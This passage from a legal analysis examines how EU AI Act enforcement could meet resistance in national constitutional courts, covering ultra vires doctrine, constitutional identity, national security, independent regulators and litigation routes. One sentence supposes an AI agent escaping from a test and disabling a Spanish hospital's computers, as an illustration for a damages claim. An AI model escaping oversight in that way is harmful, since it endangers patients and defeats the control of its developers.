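An annex to the Act lists factors for the Commission to consider, such as computing power, benchmark results and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A designation based on those users is clearly connected to trade, but a designation of an unreleased model would have to rest on its capabilities alone. A designated provider may ask the Commission to reassess the model after six months.

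The European Commission's questions and answers describe the class as the most advanced models at any given time, and others with an equivalent impact. Changing the threshold to include ordinary models would not fit that description, but the complaint would concern only how the Commission had used its power. A single state's government could ask the EU courts to annul such a change. A national constitutional court would find little in it that the country's parliament had not approved.

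The legal risk therefore differs a good deal between the EU courts and national constitutional courts:

| Measure | Target of the objection | Risk in the EU courts | Risk of a national refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on models never offered in the EU | A broad reading of the Act | High | Low, but the highest of the four |
| Access to weights and infrastructure | The Implementing Regulation, or one decision | Moderate | Very low, unless the model is unreleased |
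| Interim bans | The Implementing Regulation | High | Very low |
| Designation and threshold | One decision, or a delegated act | Depends on the figure | Very low |

These ratings are judgements, since no court has ruled on any of the four.

### Why the Code of Practice offers little to attack

The voluntary Code of Practice has the most far-reaching wording on unreleased models. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also commit to continuing development only if they judge those risks acceptable, as Pistillo sets out. An EU regulation that ordered companies to stop developing unsafe models they had no plans to sell would be an obvious candidate for a competence challenge.

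The Code is voluntary, so a company that signs it can hardly complain that the EU imposed its commitments. The EU courts annul only acts with binding legal effects, and the Code contains no binding rule for a national court to declare inapplicable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and Pandit suggested to Soares that the Commission should check whether they are keeping their commitments, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when risks become unacceptable.

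The Code could still matter in a dispute. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account what a company promised in a code. It might also reject a non-signatory's alternative measures because they require less than the Code does before a model's release. The company could then sue, but it would be challenging the Commission's decision and the interpretation of Article 55 behind it, rather than the Code itself.

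### Why a broad reading would resemble *Weiss*

To attack the AI Act directly, a national court would have to hold, against a long line of rulings, that the EU may not regulate AI products under Article 114. By contrast, the German judges in the PSPP case accepted the ECB's mandate and objected to how loosely the Court of Justice had enforced the mandate's limits in *Weiss*.

Suppose the Commission fined a developer over a model it had never offered in the EU, on the ground that an accident had affected the EU market, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in a few paragraphs. The Act itself would still be valid, so a complainant would attack the Commission's decision and the judgment upholding it, as the complainants in the PSPP case did. The Court's reasoning would also be open to a similar criticism. In *Weiss* it treated the economic effects of the bond purchases as irrelevant to the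 limits of the ECB's power, whereas here it would treat effects as enough to create a power. Almost any accident in a large AI laboratory could affect the EU market, so the requirement of "placing on the market" would no longer exclude much. A German judge could quote *Tobacco Advertising* against the Court, which ruled out a general power to regulate the market in that case.

One weakness in the comparison is that a court can misread a statute without exceeding the EU's powers under the treaties. If the legislators could have covered internal models under Article 114, even a court that wrongly reads the Act as covering them has not given the EU a power it lacked. A complainant would have to show that even an express rule would be unlawful. *British American Tobacco* makes that difficult for any duty linked to products on sale, such as guarding model weights against theft. Orders about how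 a developer designs its experiments would be easier to challenge.

The German court would also have to call the ruling incomprehensible. That would be hard if the Court of Justice relied on Article 55's reference to development and on recital 97, which would make a broad reading at least defensible. It would be easier if the ruling relied only on the effects of an escape and ignored Article 2(8). The EU's legislators could remove much of the doubt by naming internal use in Article 2, as California's legislators did in their own law. A complainant would then have to challenge the Act itself, and the Court of Justice would have to decide openly how far Article 114 lets the EU regulate work inside a laboratory.

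## Could AI rules touch a state's constitutional identity?

An AI rule can face an identity objection even when the EU has full power to adopt it, because the objection concerns what a state may never give up. In Germany, a complainant who relies on identity does not have to show a manifest breach, which is the hardest part of the *Honeywell* test. National courts find the protected core in their own constitutions, but the EU treaties also protect national identity, and the Court of Justice decides how far that treaty protection goes.

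### What Article 4(2) protects

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect its member states' national identities, "inherent in their fundamental structures, political and constitutional", including regional and local self-government. The EU must also respect essential state functions, such as keeping law and order. National security remains the responsibility of each member state alone.

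The Court of Justice weighs national identity against other interests rather than treating it as an exemption. In *Sayn-Wittgenstein* (2010), an Austrian woman had taken the title Fürstin (princess) as part of her surname after a German adopted her, and the Austrian authorities removed it from the register. The Court accepted Austria's 1919 abolition of the nobility as part of the country's identity and let the correction stand. In *Las* (2013), it ruled against a Flemish decree that required employment contracts to be in Dutch, in a case where a Dutch finance director in Antwerp had signed one in English. The Court agreed that Belgium may protect its languages, but held that Flanders should also have accepted a version in a language both sides understood.

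Both governments were defending a national rule. A state that wanted to escape the AI Act would have to persuade the Court that Article 4(2) makes the Act invalid or requires a narrow reading of it. The Court has not yet struck down an EU law on that ground.

The Court of Justice of the European Union is leaving less room for such arguments. *Between Values and Identity*, a study of the case law, finds that the Court at first said nothing about how national identity relates to the EU's common values, then balanced the two case by case, and then set stricter limits. It set the latest limit in April 2026, in a case about a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted access to LGBTI-related content. The judges found an infringement of Article 2, which lists those values, for the first time in a case against a member state, according to the Court's *Values of the European Union* (2026). They also held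 that a state cannot invoke national identity to defend a law that undermines the values, as the Urania Institute reports. Verfassungsblog's *To Identity and Beyond?* (2026) counts five places where the judges described Article 2 as part of the EU's own identity.

Few AI disputes will come near Article 2, because the judgment requires a breach to be "manifest and particularly serious" (quoted in *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). The ruling matters more because it weakens the national side's case. *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026) notes that the Court found a violation of human dignity for the first time. Dignity is central to Germany's protected core, and it is now harder to argue that only national judges will defend it.

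### The German list of sensitive fields

The German Constitutional Court has been more specific than most courts about which subjects matter to constitutional identity. In its 2009 Lisbon judgment, it named five fields in which a democracy must keep real room to decide: criminal law, the use of force by police and army, taxes and public spending, social policy, and matters of cultural importance such as family law, schools and religion. It also mentioned parts of media regulation. The judges wrote that people had always regarded these fields as sensitive, which is more a historical observation than a reason for protecting them.

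The EU may legislate in these fields. The same judgment approved a treaty that extended the EU's powers over criminal law, provided the EU used them narrowly. An EU measure harms constitutional identity only if it leaves the national parliament too little to decide.

| Sensitive field | Closest rule in the AI Act | What parliament still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | High-risk rules for AI that assesses evidence or the risk of reoffending | Offences, sentences and most of criminal procedure |
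| Police and army | Ban on live facial recognition by police in public, with exceptions | All military use, and most of policing |
| Taxes and spending | Duty to fund national supervisors | The budget |
| Social policy | High-risk rules for AI that helps decide on benefits | Who receives benefits, and how much |
| Schools, family, religion, media | Ban on emotion recognition in schools, high-risk rules for AI that marks exams | Curricula, exams, family law, church law |

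In most rows, the Act regulates a tool and leaves the policy alone. The effect in the budget row is close to trivial, since supervision will cost the federal government about €15.9 million a year and the Länder, Germany's 16 federal states, about €33.1 million, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. In the police row, however, the Act forbids something a government may want its own officers to do.

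### National security

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whichever body exercises them. The article also exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A domestic intelligence service can therefore use facial recognition to follow a suspected spy without complying with the Act, but the Act applies if the police use the same software to look for burglars.

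The exemption depends on the word "exclusively", and the Court of Justice will decide what that means. It has read a national security exemption narrowly before. Several countries required phone and internet companies to store everyone's connection records so that police and intelligence services could consult them. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), governments argued that EU law could not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court held that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security, and that an EU privacy directive covered the duty on private companies to store data. It allowed general storage only while a state faced a serious and genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review.

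The French case then went back to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The government asked it to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In *French Data Network* (21 April 2021) the judges declined, because they did not consider it their task to review whether EU acts or judgments exceed the EU's powers. But they reaffirmed that the French constitution is supreme in France. They said they would set aside an EU rule if it left a constitutional requirement, such as the fight against terrorism, without effective protection and EU law offered no equivalent protection.

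The French judges found that they did not need to set aside the Court of Justice's ruling on data storage. They held that general storage could continue because France faced a serious threat, as long as the government regularly reassessed the danger. Investigators of serious crime could reach some of the same data through rapid preservation orders, which the Court of Justice had allowed. The judges gave the government six months to amend the rules. France kept most of its system, and its judges could say they had followed the Court of Justice. A day later the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled Belgium's storage law because of the same ruling, so the outcome depended a good deal on how hard each court looked for a way to keep its country's law.

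The AI Act gives France less to object to, since its military and national security exemption covers private contractors as well as state bodies. But the express exemption mentions only AI systems, which leaves a gap for general-purpose models. A developer that sells a frontier model to banks and also supplies a version to the French army would still owe the frontier-model duties, and the Commission might want to inspect its weights and servers. France could object that the inspectors would see how the army uses the model. The Commission could answer that it needs only the commercial version. If it asked for more, the general protection for national security in Article 2(3) would support France.

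National courts would probably be readiest to resist AI rules where national security is at stake, but the legislators prevented most such disputes by including an exemption. If a dispute did arise, a court would seem more likely to follow the French method, reading the exemption generously and finding no conflict, than to refuse openly to apply the rules. The developer would still have to meet its duties for the model it sells to everyone else.

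### Police and judges

Since February 2025 the Act has banned live biometric identification by police in public places, for example by using cameras that compare every passer-by with a watch list. A member state may pass a law allowing it for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

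Under the EU ban, a parliament could not allow police to use live facial recognition against burglars. Its government could point out that policing is an essential state function under Article 4(2) and one of the sensitive fields in the Lisbon judgment, and that the ban restricts what the state may do rather than what companies may sell.

However, the ban covers one technique and leaves the police their other powers. It also protects people's privacy against the state, as national constitutions do. In 2023 the German Constitutional Court found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse data automatically. The court is unlikely to hold that an EU limit on surveillance damages the core of the Basic Law. German politicians who objected to the rules mostly wanted stricter ones. When the Bundestag passed the law implementing the AI Act in June 2026, it voted down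 opposition motions for a complete ban on biometric identification in public places.

Hungary came closer to a real clash. In March 2025 its parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride, relying on child-protection rules that the Court of Justice later condemned, and allowed the police to identify participants by facial recognition. Attending a forbidden march is not one of the Act's listed crimes, so identifying participants live would have broken the Act's ban on live identification. An identity defence would also have conflicted with Article 2 TEU. The police could have avoided the Act's ban by comparing recorded images afterwards, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not forbid.

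The Act classes as high-risk any AI that helps judges research or interpret facts and law, and a recital adds that a human must make the final decision. The Act also forbids market surveillance authorities to interfere with judicial independence, which is part of the constitutional core. This weakens any complaint that the EU is telling judges how to work. Germany limits supervision of police investigations too. Its new supervisor for police AI may check that the police documented their use of retrospective facial recognition, but not whether the investigation was lawful, according to the government's reasons for the law, published by the Bundestag.

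The police ban is the Act's most direct limit on a core state power, but interior ministries have more reason to attack it than constitutional courts do.

### Regulators that parliament cannot instruct

Under German constitutional law, voters must be able to trace public authority back to themselves. They can usually do so through ministers, who instruct officials and answer to the Bundestag. EU law often requires regulators that no minister can instruct, which interrupts this link between voters and officials.

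The leading dispute was over energy regulation. EU directives from 2009 required independent national regulators to set the terms on which companies use electricity and gas networks, but German federal regulations prescribed how the country's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), calculated network charges. The Commission sued, and Germany replied that democracy required elected bodies to set the basic rules. White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* explains that in *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), decided on 2 September 2021, the Court of Justice held that the regulator had to be independent of the legislator as well as the government. The Court saw no conflict with democracy as long as the law defined the regulator's task, courts could review its decisions and parliament kept some influence, for example over appointments.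 The law firm Becker Büttner Held, which advises companies that the agency regulates, warned of a "super-agency" that would make and apply its own law, Clean Energy Wire reports.

The AI Act requires something similar for high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control and justice. Under Article 74(8), the supervisors of these systems must be data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same standard of complete independence. Germany chose to create a new body, a three-member chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, through the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), in force since 29 July 2026. The agency's president and vice-presidents sit on the chamber, decide by majority and may not take instructions from anyone. The chamber must report to the Bundestag by 31 March each year.

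The government admitted in its reasons that this independence was in tension with democratic accountability, and offered the annual report as the answer. The report provides only mild control, since the Bundestag can debate it but cannot reverse a decision. A better answer is that the chamber makes no policy, because the legislators wrote the rules it applies. The energy regulator, by contrast, has to work out its own pricing methods. Case law also supports the chamber's independence. In the Banking Union case, the German court accepted a more independent supervisor where far more money was at stake.

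The main objection to the chamber in Germany was that it might not be independent enough. In March 2026 the Bundesrat raised this concern and warned that insufficient independence could lead to infringement proceedings. The government replied that it had already examined the question and that the chamber met the standard. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains both positions. Data protection authorities had wanted the task themselves. A constitutional complaint that the chamber is too independent would therefore have little political support.

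The rest of the German law deals with constitutional problems before they can become objections to the AI Act:

- Authorities under state law supervise the AI that public bodies of the Länder use. The government argued that a federal agency may not supervise them, because the Länder are states in their own right. The Bundesrat, although it represents them, would have preferred central supervision and feared that 16 sets of authorities would judge the same police software differently. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the Länder may now delegate the work to it.
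- When broadcasters and publishers use AI for journalism or advertising, authorities under state law that are independent of government supervise them. The government based this on press and broadcasting freedom in Article 5 of the Basic Law. If a newspaper uses AI to research a story, the media authority is responsible, but its hiring software falls to the Bundesnetzagentur.
- The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's consent to act against federal tax offices. If they cannot agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case.

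The AI Act mostly lets each state choose its authorities, so Germany could protect its federal structure and its media without refusing to apply any of the Act. The tax rule is easier to challenge, because it lets a ministry judge its own tax offices, while Article 70 of the Act requires supervisors to be impartial. Any complaint about that rule will probably come from the Commission.

None of this applies to frontier models. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss, so complaints about unaccountable independent regulators do not apply to it.

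### When a state adds rules of its own

A state may also argue that its constitution demands more protection than the AI Act gives. Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, was the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU. Article 3(4) prohibits uses of AI that harm democratic institutions and political life, or the freedom of democratic debate. Matteo Paolanti, in Verfassungsblog's *Italy’s Constitutional Gamble* (2025), sees this as a constitutional innovation because it protects democracy as a whole, while the AI Act focuses on individuals and the market. He also asks who would decide whether an AI system had harmed democratic debate, and fears the rule could become either an empty symbol or a tool for government control.

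Suppose a company sells software that writes a different campaign message for each voter. The AI Act classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. Once those rules apply, the company may sell the software if it meets the conditions. If Italy banned the software under Article 3(4), the company could argue that the Act does not allow the ban. Italy could plead national identity, and its case would be stronger than most such claims because democracy is also one of the EU's common values. But the Court of Justice could answer that the Act already covers the danger and that 27 different election rules would split the market.

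The Italian law probably avoids the clash. Article 1(2) requires courts to apply it in line with the AI Act, and another clause rules out new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. That makes Article 3(4) look more like a principle for interpreting other laws than a ban that a regulator could enforce on its own terms. Paolanti worries more broadly that every state will add its own sectoral rules and industrial policy, but that is more a problem for the single market than a threat to the primacy of EU law.

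Italian judges have also settled such a conflict without refusing to apply EU law. In 2015 the Court of Justice told them to disregard time limits that let serious VAT fraud go unpunished. The Italian Constitutional Court objected that people would then face punishment under rules they could not have foreseen. It referred the question back to the Court of Justice, which accepted the objection in 2017.

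Slovakia's challenge is broader. In September 2025 its parliament amended the constitution with 90 of 150 votes, the minimum required. The amendment recognises only two sexes and restricts adoption. It also declares that Slovakia keeps its sovereignty in matters of national identity, meaning basic cultural and ethical questions about life, dignity, family, public morality, culture and language. This includes related decisions on healthcare, science and education. Under the amendment, nothing in the constitution may count as consent to transfer powers over these matters. The Commission opened infringement proceedings that November.

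A Slovak government could try to bring AI under these headings. It might argue, for example, that education is part of the country's identity and that its schools may therefore use cameras that detect when pupils are upset. The AI Act forbids such cameras except for medical or safety reasons. The argument would be difficult to make because the Slovak text covers decisions on education only where they relate to the cultural and ethical questions. It would fail before the Court of Justice anyway, because the December 2025 judgment on Poland does not let a state define its own exceptions to EU law. A Slovak court bound by the new text could still find it hard to follow the Court of Justice. Of all the national provisions discussed here, the Slovak one is the most likely to produce a refusal to apply EU law, but in a dispute about family or gender rather than AI.

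### Why safety duties for companies are weak candidates

No constitution reserves for parliament decisions about whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or how its developer should guard the weights. To use the German identity test, a complainant would have to name something that the Bundestag must control and has lost. The Commission fines companies, so its fines do not touch the German budget. The developer may object that the duties restrict its business, but that is a complaint about fundamental rights, not constitutional identity.

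The better arguments start from how much a state might come to depend on a model. If tax offices and hospitals ran on one frontier model and the Commission ordered its withdrawal, a government could argue that the EU had disabled essential state functions. This would be a reason to delay the order or exempt public services, but not an objection to risk assessment as such. The EU courts can grant a delay by suspending the Commission's decision while they hear a case.

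A less common complaint would be that the EU's safety rules are too weak. The Basic Law obliges the state to protect life and human dignity. If a model on sale in Germany posed a grave danger and the Commission did nothing, Germany could not order a recall under the AI Act, because only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for models. A citizen could then claim that the EU had stopped the state from protecting its people. But the German court usually leaves politicians wide discretion over how to fulfil this duty, and Germany could still act on national security grounds or sue the Commission for failing to act. The claim would need an obvious danger and a long period of inaction.

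## How could an AI case reach a constitutional court?

Which court hears an AI dispute depends mainly on who made the disputed decision. Companies challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts in Luxembourg and a national authority's decisions in that country's own courts. A constitutional court comes at the end of the national route, often after years of ordinary appeals. Cases in the EU courts do not go on to a constitutional court, so a frontier developer that contests a Commission fine will not normally appear before one.

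### A fine from the Commission

If the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic ended in a fine, the fined company would have two months, plus ten days that the EU courts allow for distance, to bring an action for annulment in the General Court. It could argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke procedural rules or misapplied the AI Act, or that the Act itself goes beyond the treaties. The loser could appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, and no national court would take part at any stage.

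The closest precedent comes from the Digital Services Act. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under that law. X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each sued on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The summary in the EU General Court's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026) lists eight arguments by the Nevada-based holding company. It argues, for example, that it is not the "provider" of X, that the Commission withheld evidence, and that the Commission read duties into the law that are not in its text. The company does not dispute the EU's power to pass the Act or rely on a national constitution in any of the eight arguments.

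A frontier developer would probably choose similar arguments. Its best objections are about how to read EU law: that the AI Act does not cover unreleased models, or that the Commission gave itself the power to order interim bans. A win at the EU courts in Luxembourg would also free the developer throughout the EU, rather than only in the one country where a constitutional court could help it.

Litigation can begin only once there is an act that a court can annul. Under the July amendment, when the AI Office sends a "simple request" for information about an AI system, it must tell the company that answering is voluntary. If the Office demands the information by decision, the company must comply but can challenge the decision in court. The August requests to model providers were also labelled simple. If "simple" means the same thing there, those companies have had nothing to challenge yet.

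### Where national judges still come in

The Commission has no bailiffs of its own to collect a fine from a company that loses its case and still refuses to pay. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the Commission's fines enforceable under the civil procedure of the country where the company has assets. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic. Only the EU courts may suspend enforcement, though national courts hear complaints that officials are carrying it out irregularly. A developer could therefore complain to a court in Paris that a bailiff had seized a sister company's account, but not that the Commission had misread the AI Act.

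The same scheme appears in newer EU laws, such as the 2024 regulation on the EU's anti-money-laundering authority (Springlex, 2024). The Implementing Regulation on AI fines is less clear. It pauses the five-year period for collecting a fine while a decision of the EU courts or of a national court suspends payment. The mention of national courts probably refers to complaints about irregular enforcement, since a Commission regulation cannot give national judges a power that the treaty reserves for the EU courts. But a national judge who wanted to suspend payment could still cite it.

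A case could also arise when a Commission fine is collected, because the Commission then needs the help of national officials. In the PSPP judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court barred all German authorities and courts, not only the Bundesbank, from helping to carry out an ultra vires act. A complainant could ask the court to apply that ban to the officials who collect a fine. Such a dispute would be unusual, because companies that appeal against EU competition fines normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

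Inspections of AI developers' offices can also lead to a constitutional case, but only in limited circumstances. National judges have only a limited say in authorising a search, but the AI Office may ask a national authority to inspect a company on its behalf, and that authority's officials use their powers under national law. If they copied employees' private messages, the company could challenge the officials' conduct in a national court.

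A claim for damages could bring the validity of the AI Act before a national judge. The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they would have to rely on national law. If an AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Spanish hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer in Madrid and cite a breach of the Act's duties for frontier models. The developer might reply that those duties exceed the EU's powers. Under *Foto-Frost*, the Spanish judge could reject that defence but would have to ask the Court of Justice before accepting it.

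If the Commission had already ruled on the same incident, the Spanish judge would have less freedom. In *Masterfoods* (2000), two ice-cream makers disputed whether one could stop Irish shopkeepers from storing rival brands in the freezers it lent them. An Irish court found the practice lawful, and the Commission then found that it broke competition law. The European Court of Justice held that national courts may not contradict such a decision, even while an EU judge has suspended it. If the company has sued to annul the decision, national courts should normally wait for the result or refer a question to the Court of Justice.

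Finally, German voters can bring a case without a company. Under Article 38 of the Basic Law, they can sue their government and the Bundestag for failing to act against an EU measure, as the PSPP complainants did.

### The cost of missing the deadline

A company that misses the two-month deadline cannot bring its challenge later in a national court. This rule comes from a dispute over public aid to TWD, a yarn manufacturer in Bavaria. In 1986 the Commission found the aid unlawful and told Germany to recover it. The economics ministry sent TWD a copy of the decision and pointed out that the company could challenge it in Luxembourg. TWD did not, but when the ministry moved to recover the money in 1987, the company sued in Cologne and argued that the Commission had been wrong.

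In *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf GmbH v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1994), the European Court of Justice held that the German courts had to treat the Commission's decision as final. TWD was trying to get round a time limit, which exists so that nobody can challenge EU measures indefinitely. In *Case C-178/95* (1997), a dispute over contributions to a fund for scrapping inland barges, the court applied the rule to a company that had itself received a Commission decision.

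The rule applies only if the company could "without any doubt" have sued directly. In an earlier case, the Court of Justice let the University of Hamburg challenge a Commission decision in a German court. The decision was addressed to the member states, and the university had learned of it only when German customs relied on it to refuse a duty exemption.

A developer that the Commission fines is in TWD's position. A small company that objects to the AI Act as a whole is in a position closer to the university's, because private parties can rarely bring a direct challenge to a law passed by the Parliament and the Council. They would have to show that the law singles them out. The TWD rule therefore mainly affects frontier developers, the companies that the Commission supervises. It does not stop voters, because they could not have sued the Commission themselves.

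### When a national authority decides

A case can reach a constitutional court much more directly through national enforcement. Suppose a start-up in Cologne uses a model licensed from another company to build software that ranks job applicants. In 2028, once the high-risk rules apply, the Bundesnetzagentur orders it to take the software off the market. The start-up sues in a German court and appeals when it loses. During the proceedings, the courts may have to refer questions about the Act to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

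After losing its final appeal, the start-up has one month to lodge a constitutional complaint. The complaint would formally challenge the German judgment rather than the AI Act. Verfassungsblog points out that the Diakonie did the same in *Egenberger*, where it challenged a Federal Labour Court judgment that had followed the EU Court of Justice. The start-up would argue that the Act is ultra vires (beyond the EU's powers), so a German authority had restricted its freedom to carry on a business without a valid legal basis.

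The start-up can also make arguments that do not require the Constitutional Court to refuse to apply EU law. The court can apply German fundamental rights where the Act left the authority some choice, for example over the size of a fine, and the EU Charter where it left none. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, this gives the court ways to intervene "beyond maximal confrontation", and other German supreme courts can no longer easily sideline it by sending questions to Luxembourg. The judges also have less need for an ultra vires finding, since they can help a complainant on milder grounds.

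German judges can also refer a statute to the Constitutional Court if they think it is unconstitutional. For example, a judge might doubt that the penalties in the German law implementing the AI Act are constitutional. But *German Constitutional Court Declines to Rule on National Legislation* (Crowell & Moring, 2011) describes a case in which the court held that the referring judge must first clarify whether EU law left German legislators any discretion, if necessary by asking the EU's Court of Justice.

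The routes differ by country. In Denmark, *Ajos* reached the Supreme Court as an ordinary appeal. In Poland, the prime minister could ask the Constitutional Tribunal about a treaty article without a pending lawsuit. Italian judges can ask the Constitutional Court to review the statute that approved the EU treaties, insofar as it gives effect to a particular EU rule. The dispute over time limits for prosecuting VAT fraud reached the court this way.

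### Which companies can complain in Germany

Most leading AI developers are American, and their access to the German court is limited. The Basic Law gives fundamental rights to "domestic" legal entities, as far as the nature of the right permits. According to a headnote to the Federal Constitutional Court's *EPA* (2022), a company is domestic if its seat is in Germany, usually meaning the place where it actually centres its work. Its owners' nationality does not matter. A Californian group's subsidiary run from Munich can therefore rely on the Basic Law as fully as a German-owned company.

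Companies from other EU countries can rely on it too. Cassina, an Italian firm licensed to make furniture to Le Corbusier's designs, sued a German cigar manufacturer that had put imitations in a smoking lounge. Germany's highest civil court followed a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that letting people use the furniture did not count as distributing it, and Cassina complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Decision regarding the protection of the fundamental rights of legal entities* (2011), the court accepted that Cassina had fundamental rights under the Basic Law. EU law forbids discrimination by nationality, so Germany has to give companies from other member states the same legal protection as its own. Those companies need a sufficient connection to Germany, usually by doing business there and being able to sue and be sued in its courts.

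Cassina still lost, because the civil court was entitled to conclude that EU law left Germany no room to protect the designs more strictly. The Constitutional Court reviews such conclusions thoroughly, since a mistake would deprive a company of its German fundamental rights. But when a company complains that a court should have referred a question to the EU Court of Justice, the Constitutional Court intervenes only if the refusal was manifestly untenable.

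Companies from outside the EU can invoke fewer constitutional rights in Germany. Several firms, some of them from outside the EU, filed constitutional complaints about the appeal boards of the European Patent Office, an international body in Munich. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office’s system of appeal inadmissible* (2023) explains that the non-EU firms could not invoke the Basic Law's substantive rights. They could invoke only the procedural rights to a hearing and to the judge whom the law assigns to the case, and only against German courts. A Californian developer whose bank account was seized to collect a fine could therefore complain that a German court had failed to hear its arguments, but not that the fine restricted its business.

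A developer might want its German or Irish subsidiary to bring the case, but the subsidiary would have to show that the decision affected its own rights. That is difficult if the Commission fined only the American parent. In the X case, the Commission addressed its decision to a Nevada company.

The patent case also shows that a complaint can fail because it attacks the wrong body. All the firms had directly challenged the appeal boards' decisions, which are not acts of German public authority. The judges pointed out the problem, but the firms did not change their complaints to accuse the German government and the Bundestag of failing to ensure minimum standards of legal protection. A German AI company could make that accusation about the Commission's procedure for imposing fines. It would have to show that the procedure fell below those standards, which include an independent court, a fair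 hearing and effective remedies. The procedure would almost certainly meet them, because there are two levels of EU courts and judges have full control over the amount of a fine.

### Different answers in the meantime

National judges can provisionally suspend an EU rule while a question about its validity is pending in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice first allowed this in *Zuckerfabrik* (1991), a dispute about a levy on sugar producers. It extended the power in *Atlanta* (Case C-465/93, 1995), in which German banana importers contested EU import quotas, by letting national judges provisionally disapply a regulation. The judge must have serious doubts about the regulation's validity and refer the question to Luxembourg, unless it is already there. The applicant must face serious and irreparable damage, and the judge must take account of the EU's interests and respect what the EU courts have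 already decided. Purely financial loss does not normally count as irreparable, so a company would usually have to show something worse, such as likely insolvency.

A constitutional court can also become involved at this stage, as it did in the case of another banana importer. T. Port, a Hamburg company, warned that its small import quota could bankrupt it, but a German administrative court refused interim relief. In January 1995 the Constitutional Court found that the refusal had denied the company effective legal protection and sent the case back. The administrative court then granted extra import licences and referred questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled in 1996 that national judges may not order such relief when the real complaint is that the Commission has failed to act. For a time, German importers had a chance of getting licences that the EU rules did not provide, even though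 the Constitutional Court had not refused to apply EU law.

The AI Act could produce similar differences. If Germany and France both banned the same hiring software, a court in Cologne might suspend the German ban while a court in Paris upheld the French one. For the year or more that a preliminary ruling usually takes, employers in Düsseldorf could then use software that remained banned in Lille. This cannot happen with a Commission decision against a model provider, because no national measure implements it and only the EU courts can suspend it.

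Different courts can also reach conflicting final judgments on the same question. For example, a developer's action before the General Court, a German damages claim and a French judge's reference to the Court of Justice might all raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that the developer uses only internally. Under *Masterfoods*, national judges must wait for the EU courts only if a Commission decision is involved, and they do not always comply. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court allowed investors to enforce an arbitration award against Romania while the EU courts were still considering whether payment would be unlawful state aid. In 2024, after the United Kingdom had left the EU, the Court of Justice found in *Case C‑516/22* that the country had broken its EU obligations because its court should have waited and referred the question.

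If a constitutional court ruled without waiting for the EU Court of Justice, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did, it would be in the same position as the UK Supreme Court.

### What the AI Office takes out of national hands

The July amendment moved many disputes from national courts to the EU courts in Luxembourg. If a developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office now decides whether to order changes to the tool, and the developer has to challenge the order in the General Court. Without the AI Office's exclusive powers, a German authority could issue the order, and the developer could challenge it in the German courts and eventually in the Constitutional Court.

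The change also applies before a product goes on sale. Some high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, need a certificate from an outside testing body. The Commission is now responsible for these assessments when a system falls under its exclusive powers, although approved testing bodies must still carry them out on its behalf. A developer whose system failed would probably have to treat the result as the Commission's decision and contest it in Luxembourg, even if a laboratory in Munich had done the testing. Developers of these systems must also report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

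The companies whose models most worry safety regulators therefore have the least access to constitutional courts. The companies best placed to bring a complaint are still under national supervision, and they are mostly relatively small firms like the Cologne start-up with a dispute about a high-risk product.

This makes a refusal prompted by a company less likely, but voters can still bring a case because they do not need a German order to challenge. The transfer of enforcement to Brussels also gives them another argument, that German ministers and courts now supervise less of what happens under the Act. That argument is weak on its own, since the legislators adopted the transfer openly in a regulation.

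### How long it would take

The PSPP litigation gives a rough timetable for a voters' complaint. The right-hand column applies the same intervals to a hypothetical Commission decision of March 2027 forcing a developer to withdraw a model it had never offered in the EU.

| Step | PSPP case | AI case at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| EU institution acts | 4 March 2015 | March 2027 |
| German court refers questions | 18 July 2017 | July 2029 |
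| Court of Justice answers | 11 December 2018 | December 2030 |
| Hearing in Karlsruhe | 30 and 31 July 2019 | July 2031 |
| Judgment | 5 May 2020 | May 2032 |
| Transitional period ends | August 2020 | August 2032 |

By 2032 the developer would have replaced the model several times. The German court could move faster, but it does not control how long the EU Court of Justice takes. In the PSPP case, the German court asked for an expedited ruling and did not get one.

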